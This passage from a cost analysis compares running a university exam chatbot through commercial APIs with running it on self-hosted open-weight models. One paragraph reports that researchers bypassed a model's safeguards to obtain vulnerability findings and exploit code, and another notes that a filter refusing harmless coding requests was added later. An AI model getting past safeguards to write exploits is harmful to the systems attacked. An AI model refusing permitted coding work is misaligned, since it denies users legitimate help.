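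Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how idle time affects cost. He ran three open-weight models on H100 cards, sent them between 1 and 200 requests a second, and divided the rental price by the number of tokens the models wrote. Llama 3.1 8B cost $7.60 per million output tokens at one request a second, $0.79 at ten and $0.31 at full load. Full load was unusable for chat, however, because the slowest 1% of users would have waited more than seven seconds for the first word.

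The exam chatbot receives one request every 17 seconds on average, far below Patil's lightest load. By his method, its output would cost about $112 per million tokens at the Azure price. The small API model costs $1.67 per million output tokens, including the cost of input.

Patil tested with random text and caching switched off, so a real chatbot with repeated instructions would do somewhat better under heavy load than his figures show. For the single-card tests, he counted only half the rent of a two-card machine, so an institution renting the whole machine would pay twice as much. Neither point changes the result at low volumes, where rent is most of the cost.

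### Published break-even studies

Many published comparisons are more favourable to self-hosting, mostly because they assume heavily used hardware and leave out labour costs. Pan and colleagues compared nine open-weight models with commercial APIs at 2025 prices. Small models on a single consumer graphics card paid for themselves in three months or less, while the largest took up to 69 months. The comparison counted only graphics cards and electricity, leaving staffing and maintenance to future work. It also assumed full use for eight hours a day, 20 days a month.

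Their results have also aged quickly. In their example, a $2,000 card running Qwen3-30B breaks even against GPT-5 after 2.5 months. At GPT-6 Luna's API price, with everything else unchanged, breaking even takes 71 months, longer than the five years assumed above for the server. The two API models aren't equivalent, but Luna is probably the closer match for a 30-billion-parameter model.

Pan and colleagues also describe 50 million tokens a month as an extremely high volume. The exam chatbot uses about 580 million, which cost $76 a month with the small API model, so a threshold in tokens means little without the prices behind it.

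Knoop and Holtmann tested consumer cards for small and medium-sized businesses. They found that hardware breaks even in under four months at 30 million tokens a day, and that electricity costs at most $0.04 per million tokens at American prices. With the exam chatbot's mix of input and output, 30 million tokens a day now cost about $4 on the small API model. A $2,000 card would therefore need about 17 months to pay for itself, even with free electricity and no staff costs. The exam chatbot uses only 19 million tokens a day, so the card would take even longer to pay for itself.

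At the expensive end, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts a server with eight Nvidia B300 cards at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. One year's share of that would cover the small API model's bill for about 220 exam chatbots. Most university chatbots are used lightly or in bursts, and according to the paper, APIs may remain cheaper in those cases.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one developer's work with a coding agent cost $8,785 through Claude's API, $10,752 on four B200 cards reserved for that developer, and only $2,560 on a shared server. The comparison is rough, because the Claude setup processed about 17 times as many tokens. Coding agents also use far more text than a chatbot that answers questions about exams.

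### Figures from public institutions

Public bodies seldom publish the full cost of using a language model. Massachusetts is an exception for licence costs, and its contract with OpenAI works out at about $108 a year per employee. That pays for a general staff assistant, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a public chatbot.

For self-hosting, the research cluster's hourly rate of $0.90 is the closest figure to a real internal price. At that rate, the German plan's 20 cards for every 50,000 users would cost about $158,000 a year, or $3.15 per user. The rate may leave out salaries or the purchase of the machines, since the paper doesn't break it down. The German service also needs staff to keep it running, just as Blablador has a small team. Four people at $80,000 each would add $320,000 a year, about twice the cost of the cards.

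### Falling prices

The price of a given level of quality has dropped sharply, which is a strong reason not to buy hardware early. In October 2025 Anthropic charged $1 and $5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It now charges a tenth of that for Haiku 5.5, so the exam chatbot's yearly bill would have fallen from $9,125 to $913 in a little over a year. Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku* describes Haiku 4.5 as matching the older Sonnet 4 on coding and agent tasks at a third of the price.

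OpenAI has made similar cuts. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists its small GPT-5.6 Luna model at $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output from 30 July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) put the reduction at roughly 80% and reported pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. This competition lowers prices even for institutions that never self-host.

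Prices for leading models have fallen more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. A university will see most of the fall in prices if it stays with a model that is good enough, but little of it if it always moves to the newest leading model.

Buying a server today locks in today's price for five years, although the owner can still benefit from better open-weight models, which may run on the same cards. A university unsure of its future use loses little by starting with an API, measuring its traffic for a year and then comparing the costs again.

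### Price rises and retired models

Prices sometimes go up. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost four times as much as its predecessor, although customers had expected the same price, as Tech.co's *Anthropic’s New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already* reported. The increase would have added $6,800 a year to the cost of the exam chatbot. Prices can also rise when an introductory offer ends. Anthropic launched one model at $2 and $10 with a planned rise to $3 and $15 after 31 August 2026, and a council that set its budget in spring could easily have missed the date.

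Providers also retire models. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces reported in *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026) that API calls to Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 would start to fail on 15 June 2026. Anthropic had released both in May 2025, so a chatbot built on them at launch had to switch models after about 13 months. Providers sometimes shut down a whole service, as OpenAI did with its Videos API in September.

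Farinas and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer open-weight models. Institutions can estimate the cost of a forced move to a new model. If two members of staff each mark 200 test answers at five minutes an answer, the work takes about 33 hours and costs about $1,700. That is nearly twice the small model's yearly token bill, and it excludes the time spent rewriting instructions that don't work with the new model. A self-hosting university also has to test new models, but it chooses when.

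New terms, such as Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, can force the same kind of work.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026

A provider can also lose the right to offer a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US government export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

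The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality as requests came in. A better check would not have helped a European university, since nearly all its students are foreign nationals under American law.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, found that weaker ones could do the same, and called the order a misunderstanding. This is the company's own account, and it had a large commercial interest in the dispute, but it says a US government testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

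The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. The model came back with a stricter filter, which blocks harmless requests more often during coding work and passes them to an older model. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

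A chatbot that relied only on Fable 5 would have been down for 19 days. The exam chatbot would have missed 19,000 conversations in that time. If one in four had become a six-minute phone call, staff would have spent 475 hours on them, at a cost of nearly $24,000. Few public bodies are likely to have built a chatbot on a model that was three days old, and one case is not enough to estimate how often this will happen. It does show that access can end within hours, for reasons unrelated to the customer.

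The cheapest protection is a second model that the university has already tested, and a setting that switches the chatbot to it. Another Claude model would have been enough in June. The university would need a second provider if an order covered a whole company, and a model hosted elsewhere or in-house if it covered all American providers.

### Compliance, breaches and leaving a supplier

A data protection impact assessment takes staff time under every arrangement. With an outside provider, staff must also check the provider's terms and subcontractors, and recheck them when they change. Suppose the first assessment takes 100 hours, or 140 with an outside provider, and each later yearly review takes 20 hours, or 30 with a provider. At $50 an hour, the five-year total is 180 hours ($9,000) without a provider and 260 hours ($13,000) with one.

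A breach adds costs that are hard to predict. The institution has to find out what leaked, inform the regulator (within 72 hours under the GDPR, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk), and possibly write to everyone affected and answer their calls. Keeping less text reduces these costs, because an institution that deletes chats after a week has far fewer people to inform than one that keeps them for three years.

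The cost of leaving a provider depends mostly on decisions made at the start. If the university's server keeps the conversation history and the search index, a developer may only need to change the API address and key, then run the tests again. Features hosted by the provider make leaving harder. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's examples) to new users, and existing fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the models they are based on. A university that relied on a fine-tuned model would have to start again elsewhere.

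The vendor of a finished chatbot may hold the documents, settings and logs. The contract should state the notice period, the format in which the vendor will return this material, and when it will confirm deletion. These terms are much easier to get before signing.

### Five years of the exam chatbot

The next table adds up these costs for 1,000 conversations a day, with no growth or price changes. It assumes one re-test a year with an API or shared service, and two in five years on the university's own server. Leaving takes 80 hours with an outside organisation and 20 hours without one. In the last column, five institutions split the cost of the server and its staff.

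| Cost over five years | Small model by API | Leading model by API | Own server, small model | Server shared by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, or hardware, power and hosting | $4,600 | $365,000 | $19,800 | $4,000 |
| Staff to run the model | $0 | $0 | $80,000 | $16,000 |
| Compliance | $13,000 | $13,000 | $9,000 | $13,000 |
| Re-testing | $8,300 | $8,300 | $3,300 | $8,300 |
| Leaving | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
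| Total | $29,900 | $390,300 | $113,100 | $45,300 |

Tokens are only 15% of the total in the first column, so comparing token prices is a poor way for a council to choose between small models. The result depends heavily on the assumption of one day of staff time a week. At two hours a week, the university's own server would cost about $58,000 over five years.

On these assumptions, keeping the text in-house costs $83,000 more over five years than using the small API model, or 4.6 cents more per conversation. With a shared server, the difference is less than a cent per conversation. The extra cost is much easier to justify for a service where people describe violence at home or their immigration status than for one that answers questions about rubbish collection.

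The risk of a breach alone may not justify the extra money. If a serious breach cost the university $500,000, its own server would have to reduce the yearly chance of one by more than three percentage points to justify the expense. A badly maintained server could increase that chance. But this calculation includes only the university's losses and leaves out the harm to a student whose diagnosis leaks. The legal test is therefore the risk to the student, not the risk to the university.

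Sending only the sensitive questions to an in-house model saves less than one might expect, because the server and the person who maintains it cost the same whether they handle 135 of every 1,000 questions, as in the earlier example, or all of them. A small institution that wants this protection would do better to send its sensitive questions to a shared service or, if there are few enough, to its own staff.
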